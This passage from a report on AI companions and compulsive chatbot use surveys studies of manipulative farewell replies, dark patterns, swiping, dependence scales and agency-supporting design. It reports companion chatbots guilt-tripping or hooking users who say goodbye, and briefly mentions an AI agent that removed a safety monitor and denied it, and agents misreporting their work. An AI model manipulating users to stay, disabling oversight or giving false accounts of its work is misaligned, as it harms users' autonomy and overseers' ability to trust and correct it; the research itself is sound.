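In the same study, users who thought a chatbot could plan and act for itself tended to feel more of a relationship with it. This is hard to reconcile with a desire for control, since a character that only repeats its user's words isn't much company. Swiping may let users have both. The chatbot writes the replies, so it can still surprise them, but only the surprises they like stay in the conversation.

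### When the user says goodbye

Some users say goodbye to an AI companion before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in about 12% of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In long conversations the share could exceed half. A farewell signals to the app that the user has decided to leave but is still there to read one more message.

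The researchers had an AI model play the user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Flourish never tried to keep the user from leaving. On the other five apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty, some offered a reason to stay, and some ignored the goodbye.

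The companies may not have planned this. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably protest when a user leaves. But a company that trains its chatbots to prolong conversations would have little reason to remove such protests.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

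| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

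When an AI companion answered a goodbye by promising one more thing, people stayed about six times as long as they did after a neutral farewell, and those who read the reply were no more inclined to quit the app. A company that tested these replies against one another would therefore probably keep the one users are least likely to resent.

People seem to have stayed out of curiosity in that case. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only this reply and the neutral one. The promise raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't raise enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that people can stay longer without expecting to enjoy it more. The evidence that curiosity was the cause is weaker because it rests on a correlation between how curious people said they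 were and how long they stayed.

People angered by a reply tended to write more but didn't stay longer, which suggests they were telling the bot off as they left. Guilt made no measurable difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, after the character had grabbed them by the arm.

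The delays were short, at most about 80 extra seconds on average, and Jessie was a stranger to the participants. These results don't show that such replies keep people chatting for whole evenings. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might feel guilt that these participants didn't, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

Manipulative goodbyes, in which a character pleads with a user to stay or grabs her arm, thwart her autonomy. They don't make her feel freer, so they don't fit the test for exploiting a desire for control. They do show the limits of her control, because even on a service with editing tools, she would have to stay in the conversation to delete the plea.

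Cancelling a subscription can be harder than ending a chat. When Rauh and colleagues told the companions they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most replied with sadness or asked them to explain themselves. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" These were single messages, but the researchers also found that four of the five apps gave unclear instructions for unsubscribing.

### Levels, daily coins and another reply

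Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns in the five apps. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users' choices or information to benefit the maker at the users' expense, whether or not anyone intended it. The patterns range from large "subscribe" buttons to misleading claims about a character's memory. The count depends on judgment, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing. They didn't measure how the patterns affected users.

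Some of these features imitate competence. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. The level rises as she does certain things in the app, and this unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". A rising level looks like progress in getting to know someone, but she could reach the next one without becoming a better listener, just as a player can level up in a role-playing game without becoming more skilled. The same three apps give users virtual money for opening them each day, and Linky puts this reward on the page that sells subscriptions.

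A chatbot can also manipulate people through what it writes, and tailor its messages to each person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites DarkBench, a test that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes people addicted to escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companions and "epistemic rabbit holes". It argues that companies encourage attachment by making software seem to care, and rarely check whether their users are becoming addicted.

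Swiping is the control most like a slot machine, because the user repeats the same small action and can't predict what she will get. In a comment quoted by TechIssuesToday, one Character.AI user joked about deleting a message and having the character send it again "after swipe 30".

The first few swipes are more worthwhile than the thirtieth. If the quality of replies varies at random, the second reply has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the tenth has a one in ten chance, and the thirtieth has a one in thirty chance. But the app doesn't show the user that her chances have fallen, and the next reply could always be the perfect one. If the app lets her return to earlier replies, as Caveduck does, she has an advantage over a gambler because she can't lose what she has already found.

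Swiping may also change what she expects from people. The best of nine random replies will, on average, be better than 90% of the replies the chatbot would write. A friend replies once, usually while tired or thinking about something else.

These numbers don't show whether swiping keeps people up at night. A company could run a test that limits a random half of its users to three swipes per message. If those users spent less time in the app than the others and were more often glad of the time they spent, unlimited swiping had probably been prolonging use that people didn't want.

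### Practice or retreat

Defenders of AI companions see them as a place to practise. A shy person can try out a conversation without anyone laughing at her, and a Reddit user in Huang and colleagues' study recommended companions for this purpose. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees built a simulator in which he rehearses social situations with characters who approach relationships in different ways. Another said that talking to an AI had made her more confident and made her want more human company, though she couldn't tell whether this came from the constant affirmation or from working through her problems. Rewinding a conversation could also help someone who dreads apologising to his brother, because he can try the apology three ways in an evening.

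The opposing view is that an easy relationship makes other relationships feel harder. A companion is always available and never needs a favor. One Reddit user, who worked odd hours and always second-guessed himself around people, began to look forward to getting home to his chatbot. Another trusted AI more than some friends. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), a review of earlier research, lists a lack of friction among the harmful patterns because it makes impulsive use easy. In the three-week study mentioned earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that flattering AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. That is the best evidence for this view so far, but it concerns flattery rather than the power to edit or rewind.

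Both views could be right, depending on whose words the user changes. A man who rewrites his own apology and watches how the reply changes may learn something about apologising, provided the character reacts roughly as a person would. If he instead rewrites the character's reply so that it forgives him, he learns nothing about apologising and misses a chance to practise dealing with someone who stays angry. Researchers could use chat logs to find out which kind of editing is more common, but not whether it affects users' lives.

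People's reports of feeling more confident can't decide between the two views, because both predict that users will feel confident while they are talking to a companion. Researchers would have to see how they get on with people. They could randomly give shy adults one of three things for three months: a companion with every control, a companion that lets them redo their own lines but not the character's, or no companion. Each participant would then talk to a stranger, and judges who didn't know the groups would rate the conversation. For six months afterwards, the researchers would count how often participants made plans with other people, ask how tiring they found it, and check whether they still used the companion. (Randomised trials of prolonged chatbot use come next.)

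If companions are good practice for human relationships, their users should do better in conversation with a stranger, see more people and gradually need the companion less. If companions mainly make human relationships feel unmanageable, users should make fewer plans with people, find those plans more tiring and keep going back to the app. If only the users who couldn't edit the character's lines improved, designers would have reason to remove the editing feature.

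## How common is compulsive use of AI, and do the products cause it?

To identify compulsive use of AI products, researchers have to look for failed attempts to stop and for harm, because long hours alone don't make use compulsive. Most rely on questionnaires adapted from research on other addictions.

### Questionnaires borrowed from other addictions

The closest existing diagnosis is gaming disorder. In ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, it means losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite the harm. The gaming must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year. DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, includes the condition only as a proposal. It lists nine symptoms, such as preoccupation, distress when unable to play, and failed attempts to cut down. Five of the nine within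 a year would be enough for a diagnosis, so someone could qualify without having tried to stop.

Neither manual has a diagnosis for chatbots, so researchers have built their own scales. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from ones for social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. Many of the scales combine different things in one score. One included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which is about control, and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which is about attachment. It also included "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which a contented user could agree with. Another scale, which five later studies reused, covers the fear of becoming obsolete, so a translator who worries about her job would score points on it even if she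 rarely used a chatbot.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) used a better scale in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which follows the criteria for internet gaming disorder. Its items cover preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding one's use from others, and turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. But they left out the item that comes closest to what makes use compulsive, trying to cut down and failing, because it overlapped with another questionnaire in their survey.

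### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to measuring ChatGPT addiction with scales modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They counted at least four such scales. These criteria can make an ordinary habit look like an illness. An accountant who thinks about her spreadsheets at breakfast, uses them more each year and gets irritable when they crash has something like preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal, but nobody would treat her for addiction. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues would call a behaviour addictive only with convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. They found no such evidence for chatbots, and they warn that the addiction label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

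Shen (2026) accepts that researchers shouldn't treat everyday behaviour as illness, but argues that avoiding this may leave real problems undiagnosed. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments by people struggling with excessive chatbot use, whose symptoms matched the established criteria for behavioural addictions. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which ruin other people's lives.

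Both sides can be right, because the Reddit posts are good evidence that some people can't control their use but don't show that a high questionnaire score identifies them. Suh and colleagues point out that high scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale correlated with depression and distress when its makers tested it, so it probably measures something beyond heavy use. However, a depressed person may use a chatbot heavily without having lost control. A year after Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues made their objection, the evidence still doesn't meet their standard. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a new review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots found meaningful bonds but not enough evidence of a distinct behavioural addiction.

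### Why a good test can still mislead

Even an accurate questionnaire gives a misleading count when the problem is rare. Suppose that 3% of chatbot users are compulsive, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity).

Out of 1,000 users, 30 are compulsive and the test catches 27 of them. The other 970 are not compulsive, but the test wrongly flags 97. So 124 people test positive, about 12% of the total, and most of them are fine:

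$$P(\text{compulsive} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.03}{0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.97} \approx 0.22$$

A newspaper that reported the 12% as the rate of compulsive use would exaggerate the problem fourfold. A doctor could still use the test to decide whom to interview, because only three of the 876 people who test negative are compulsive.

A researcher could correct the 12% by subtracting the expected false positives, but a small error in the specificity would greatly change the result. If the test were 88% specific instead of 90%, the same 124 positives would imply that only about 0.5% of users were compulsive. To measure specificity, clinicians would have to interview users and decide which were compulsive, and they don't yet agree on what counts as compulsive use.

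### How many people are affected?

Surveys of emotional use produce the largest numbers. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that a similar share of adults who use generative AI turn to it for mental health support, as do almost half of those in severe distress. Emotional use includes asking a chatbot how to cope with a bereavement, and most of it is presumably not compulsive.

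Asking people whether they feel dependent produces different results. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four, about a quarter, agreed that they felt dependent. Yet this group's overall scores on existing dependence scales were all on the "disagree" side. They used chatbots more often than the others, typically several times a day, but session length didn't reliably differ between the two groups.

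Few of these 74 young adults were attached to an AI companion, and only five used chatbots for reasons such as talking to favourite characters. The group described dependence as constantly using chatbots to save effort and to think for them. One had relied entirely on AI to pass a mathematics class. Another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision.

Milton and colleagues conclude that scales modelled on addiction miss how AI dependence feels to users. But these users may have meant "dependent" the way a commuter depends on her car. People use such words loosely, and Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans consider themselves addicted to their phones. Both readings probably fit some of the 74. The mathematics student got the pass he wanted, though he may later wish he had learned more. The person who can't decide anything alone seems to have lost some control.

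The lowest figures come from a survey by Suh and colleagues, which followed up 114 American adults a year after an experiment on AI use. Their average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people, or 6%, scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". With so few participants, sampling error alone could put the true share above the midpoint anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The survey may also have missed some of the people most at risk, because those who didn't return had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition.

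| What researchers counted | Whom they asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any social or emotional use in the past year | 2,028 British adults (Kirk and colleagues) | 33% |
| Daily social or emotional use | The same adults | 4% |
| Feeling dependent | 290 weekly users aged 18–25 in the US (Milton and colleagues) | 26% |
| Problematic-use score above the midpoint | 114 American adults (Suh and colleagues) | 6% |
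| Problematic-use score of "somewhat agree" or higher | The same adults | 0% |

These figures suggest that serious problems are far less common than emotional use or a feeling of dependence, but the samples are too small and too different from one another to give a rate. None of the figures measures compulsive use, because none counts people who repeatedly tried to cut down, failed, and suffered for it. Researchers also disagree on who is most at risk. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, younger people and men had more trouble, but more than half of those studies sampled college or university students. Suh and colleagues sampled a wider age range and found that older people reported more trouble.

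AI companies record how often each person returns and how late they stay. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, concerns emotional use. Suh and colleagues note that emotional conversations seem to be concentrated among the more engaged users. But usage records, like programmers' timestamps, don't show who had meant to stop earlier.

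At least some regular users stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year, and 108 of the 439 who answered the second survey no longer used chatbots at all. The true share could be quite different, because another 743 people never answered that survey.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but addiction can separate them. A gambler may crave the casino more each month while enjoying it less. If an AI companion had this effect, falling enjoyment would no longer limit how much people used it.

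Kirk and colleagues tested for this in a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional topics or about British politics.

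Over time, liking fell while at least some signs of wanting rose. Participants at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. They also grew sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness rose slightly faster with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

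The changes were small, though. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points over the month, and the gap narrowed mostly because people came to like the cold versions better. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect that loss rather than a stronger craving.

Sadness is also an indirect measure of wanting. Participants followed a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have chosen to chat for longer. At the end, they could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it once. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, and people may have said goodbye simply to be polite.

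The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, the pattern one might expect in dependence. Chance alone could produce that figure, since a quarter of people would land in that group if both trends were coin tosses. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, about one more in every 11 did. A chatbot's design can therefore shift people towards this pattern, though the trial doesn't show that they go on to use it compulsively.

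The second-warmest version of the model produced the most engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the second-warmest version, and that models were getting warmer. They add that training models on users' immediate reactions favours warmth, because warmth appeals most at first.

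### Trials of talking to a chatbot every day

In another four-week trial, from a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues gave 981 people a chatbot and randomly varied whether it used text or one of two voices, and what kind of conversation they had with it. According to Milton and colleagues, people who used it for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it problematically. But participants chose how long to use it, so the randomisation can't establish whether longer use made people lonely, lonely people used it for longer, or both.

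To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign people to different levels of AI use. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group from a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 and reports that the chatbot group ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

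This is strong evidence that daily personal chats can do some harm on average, because the groups differed only by chance and the instruction to chat. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warm AI on emotional or social health, but that doesn't contradict this result. Everyone in their main comparison talked to an AI for a month, so it couldn't detect any harm common to all the versions. Neither trial shows that people lost control of their use. Fréget and colleagues' participants chatted every day because researchers had asked them to.

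People's behavior after a trial ends is better evidence of whether a habit has formed. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 new university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student chosen at random, or keeping a short journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted a student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue afterwards, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers.

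*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This might be because word games offer a small success every day, but they are also short and easy to fit into a routine.

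Suh and colleagues followed up on an experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day for five weeks, while 60 used AI as they normally would. Neither group reported more dependence at the end of the five weeks. Among those who returned a year later, the researchers couldn't detect any lasting difference in problematic use between the groups.

A few weeks of assigned chatting therefore doesn't seem to give the average person a habit they can't break. These trials provide much less evidence about rare cases, because if 3% of people were susceptible, each group in Li and colleagues' trial would have contained only about three of them. People who are assigned ten minutes a day may also react differently from someone who discovers an AI companion alone during a bad winter.

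### Do troubled people use chatbots more?

A woman whose marriage is ending may talk to a chatbot for hours because she is lonely, so a survey could find that heavy users are lonely even if chatbots didn't cause it. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, and using them seemed to make people lonelier over time.

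The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites evidence that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. It describes the research on AI companions as mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and some find no measurable effect. In a survey it cites of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity.

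Suh and colleagues found that people's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use a year later. Those who had used it at all for escape or for company scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale of problematic use than those who hadn't. How often people used AI explained only about a fifth of such links. Motives could therefore be a useful early warning, but the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may have had the problem from the start. At the follow-up, lonelier people had higher scores, but loneliness before the original experiment had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later. If loneliness came first, one would expect the reverse, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample of 114.

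Chatbots could contribute to compulsive use even if vulnerable people are more likely to use them heavily. Similarly, some people are more prone to gambling problems than others, and a machine designed to keep them playing can still make those problems worse. But part of the difference between heavy and light chatbot users would then come from the users' vulnerability rather than the product.

### What little the research says about mastery

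Hardly any of this work measures autonomy or competence. Kirk and colleagues came fairly close by asking how helpful people found the AI. Participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so a feeling of getting more done can't easily explain why people became more attached to the warm versions. Milton and colleagues used self-determination theory to interpret what young adults wrote, but didn't measure whether chatbots satisfied or frustrated their needs.

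In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argue that the need for competence could contribute to compulsive use. In their account, ChatGPT helps people do things well, which satisfies that need and absorbs them until they lose track of time. Eventually they may find it hard to disconnect. The researchers concede that fears of addiction lack sufficient evidence and argue for doing the research.

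Dagnino and colleagues found that compulsive use of AI was consistently associated with low self-esteem or little belief in one's own abilities, and that over-reliance was associated with academic stress and frustrated needs. Problem gaming is similar, in that frustration in daily life is the more reliable predictor. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who used chatbots to improve their abilities were more likely to feel dependent, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation for using chatbots to manage feelings was almost the same, at 0.35.

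Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a desire for mastery does not drive problematic AI use. People who used AI to learn, find information or improve their abilities had somewhat higher scores for problematic use a year later, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for what they called emotional use. They measured this with two statements, one about managing feelings and the other about using AI "to overcome certain difficulties". A student stuck on a physics problem could agree with the second, so part of what the researchers counted as emotional may have been a wish to feel capable.

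Several of Milton and colleagues' participants said their confidence had fallen. One wrote, "maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think I do". Another felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things alone. If chatbots make people feel capable during use and incapable afterwards, people would have a reason to keep coming back. Researchers could look for this contrast by asking the same people how capable they feel while using a chatbot and again the next day, when they have to work without it.

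## Which designs give people real skill and real control?

To find out whether a product leaves people more capable and more free, a company has to measure what they can later do unaided, whether their choices changed the result, and whether they still think a week later that the time was worthwhile. Hours of use and return visits are not enough.

The skill test should come some weeks later and cover something the person will really have to do without the AI. A good test for the man with the running club would be to give him a broken sign-up form and see whether he notices.

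An AI agent can do the same job several times, so a company can easily test whether users' choices matter. Suppose an agent offers a user three plans for a website and he picks one. The company could have the agent build all three, then show him the results without labels and ask which plan he chose. If users are right only a third of the time, no better than guessing, the choice made no difference they could recognize and gave them no empowerment in the sense explained at the start.

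The question about endorsement should concern one particular evening, because someone asked about the product in general may answer with an opinion of AI.

### Questionnaires and guidelines

*Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* provides a questionnaire that designers can use to learn how a product makes people feel. Its 12 statements cover autonomy, competence, relatedness to other people and relatedness to the technology itself, with three on each. The researchers tested it in four studies with 821 people, using products that included a banking chatbot and a home rehabilitation robot.

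The paper also recommends more customisation when the autonomy score is low, and more explanation and positive feedback when the competence score is low. A designer could follow this advice and make the product worse, because undeserved praise may raise the competence score as much as deserved praise does. The paper describes autonomy as feeling control over one's decisions, although Peters and colleagues warned designers not to confuse autonomy with control. The scale is most useful alongside a test of ability. A designer should worry if people feel very competent with a product but can do nothing new a month later.

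Peters (2021), in *Wellbeing supportive design*, turned research on self-determination theory into 14 rules of thumb for designers, with 28 strategies for applying them. Nine of the rules concern autonomy, three competence and two relatedness. Here is how three of the strategies might work in the running club's coding agent:

- **Support reflection.** Peters describes a program that trains medical students to talk to patients. It told them what share of the time they had been talking, and left them to decide whether it was too much. At midnight, the coding agent could similarly mention that the last 12 requests had all been about reminders.
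- **Use rewards as feedback on effort and progress.** The agent wouldn't give the man a badge for coming back every day. It could point out that he found tonight's fault himself, when last week he had needed help.
- **Make the challenge customisable.** When something breaks, he could choose whether the agent repairs it, shows him the faulty line or asks him where he would look.

Peters's advice on streaks is less clear. She warns that rewards for engagement tend to feel like pressure, but she also lists the streaks in some fitness apps as an example of good feedback. The difference is probably that a running streak counts something the user wants to do anyway, while a streak for opening an app counts only how often they open it.

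Peters admits that her rules have been tested less than the well-known guidelines for making software easy to use, which came from hundreds of user tests. Hers come mostly from fields such as teaching, coaching and therapy, and she expects testing to change them.

### Hints, predictions and honest reports

Hints seem to protect learning better than answers do. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, practising with ordinary ChatGPT harmed students' later exam results. A third group used a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of answers. These students did 127% better in practice than those without AI, but only about as well in the exam, which they took without the chatbot. So the hints prevented the harm, but the gain in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

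Another option is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simply explaining its advice did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose designs by user ratings would have rejected the most effective ones.

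The evidence for honest progress reports is less direct. It comes from slot machines, where the negative sound made players react to disguised losses more as they did to ordinary losses. A coding agent could similarly report that eight of ten tests passed and name the two that failed. The report should come from a separate check, because agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

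Honest reports may not shorten sessions. A user who learns that two tests failed has a reason to stay and fix them, and she may be glad she did.

### Stopping points and limits

Some of the best evidence on time limits comes from an experiment with about 2,000 American Android users, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song described in *Digital Addiction* (2022). A randomly chosen group got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, they spent 22 minutes a day less on social media, video and web browsing, a fall of 16%, although nobody paid them to use the tool.

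The researchers also paid randomly chosen participants to cut down on app use for three weeks. Participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. People who want to use an app less will probably do better with a limit that stays in place than with a temporary cutback.

A pause can also help. The app one sec makes people wait for a breath before a chosen app opens, then offers them the chance to turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. People turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open the chosen apps 37% less often than in the first. The effect didn't seem to wear off, but the study had no comparison group, and people who install such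 an app presumably want to cut down already. In a separate experiment, the offer to turn back had the strongest effect of the app's features.

These studies concerned phones, and a conversation with an AI has fewer obvious places to interrupt. A coding agent has one whenever a task passes its tests. It could save a note of what comes next and offer to stop there, so that the user doesn't fear losing her place. A reminder that appears every two hours may arrive in the middle of a repair, when she is most likely to dismiss it. (Some laws require reminders, as the next section explains.)

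AI companions have another obvious stopping point, because many users say goodbye. Users lose nothing if the reply doesn't try to make them feel guilty for leaving. But a company that removed only the guilt-inducing pleas would still have the more effective trick of promising that the companion has one more thing to say.

### Who should set the limit?

Limits can themselves frustrate autonomy, as deadlines do. If an engineer's AI agent shuts down at eleven while she is repairing a hospital's booking system, she will rightly feel thwarted by the limit.

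A limit that a user sets for herself carries out her own decision. In *Digital Addiction*, changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could decide in advance how much to use an app. But such limits help only the people who set them. Someone who doesn't realise how late he stays up, or who expects to be more sensible tomorrow, may never set one.

Limits imposed on everyone cover these people, but they also restrict Alon Sabi, the developer who enjoyed his late nights, and people learn to look for ways around them. Peters accepts that a small frustration can be worthwhile if it prevents a larger one later, and recommends giving people a clear reason for it.

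A sensible compromise for adults would be to ask every user at the start of a session when they plan to stop, remind them at that time, and let them continue if they want to. This reaches people who would never look for a setting, and users still set their own limits. A company could offer stricter limits to those who repeatedly continue past their stopping time and later say they regret it.

### Do AI models support their users' agency?

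A product's limits and reminders matter less if the model itself encourages people to depend on it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they believe support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. For each kind, an AI wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI scored the models' replies out of ten, deducting points for specified faults. In the test of whether a model encourages learning, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving the final answer.

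| What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respect a user's unusual values instead of steering them to conventional ones | 42% |
| Correct a false statement in the message | 40% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39% |
| Help a student think without giving the answer | 34% |
| Decline to be the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |
| Ask about missing information | 24% |

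The result on learning is worse than it looks, because the imaginary students had asked for guidance without the answer. The typical reply explained each step and then gave the answer anyway. Models trained mainly to answer questions apparently give the answer even when the user wants to work it out. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62%, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 43%.

Newer models weren't reliably better. They asked many more clarifying questions than most older ones, but Anthropic's scores for refusing personal relationships fell from about 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to 12–24% in the Claude 4 generation. Whether that was a decline depends on one's view of AI companions, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider it appropriate for a model built as a companion to agree to be one.

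People also disagree about which replies support agency. The researchers had 468 people rate 900 replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32.

Each test was one message and one reply, so it can't show whether a model makes someone dependent over several months. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximise the scores. A model trained that way might ask clarifying questions about everything, which would irritate an experienced user who had left a detail open on purpose.

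### Training an assistant to stop at decisions

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposed training an AI assistant to increase the influence that a person's own actions have on what happens next. The assistant can then help without knowing the person's goal, whereas most methods train it to guess that goal and pursue it.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing something anyone could have predicted, and a great deal when making a decision. So the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when a decision comes up. To find that point, they took programs that were already written and had a language model estimate the probability of each next stretch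 of text. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch that satisfied

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

Here *π̂* is the model's estimated probability of the whole stretch, *i* is its length in tokens, and *η* is a threshold chosen by the researchers. A threshold of 0.32 means that the stretch must have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 84%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 42%. The assistant would learn to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

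Eighteen people then tried both this assistant, with a looser threshold, and an untrained one whose suggestions had a maximum length. They worked on a programming problem with each for 15 minutes, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
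| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

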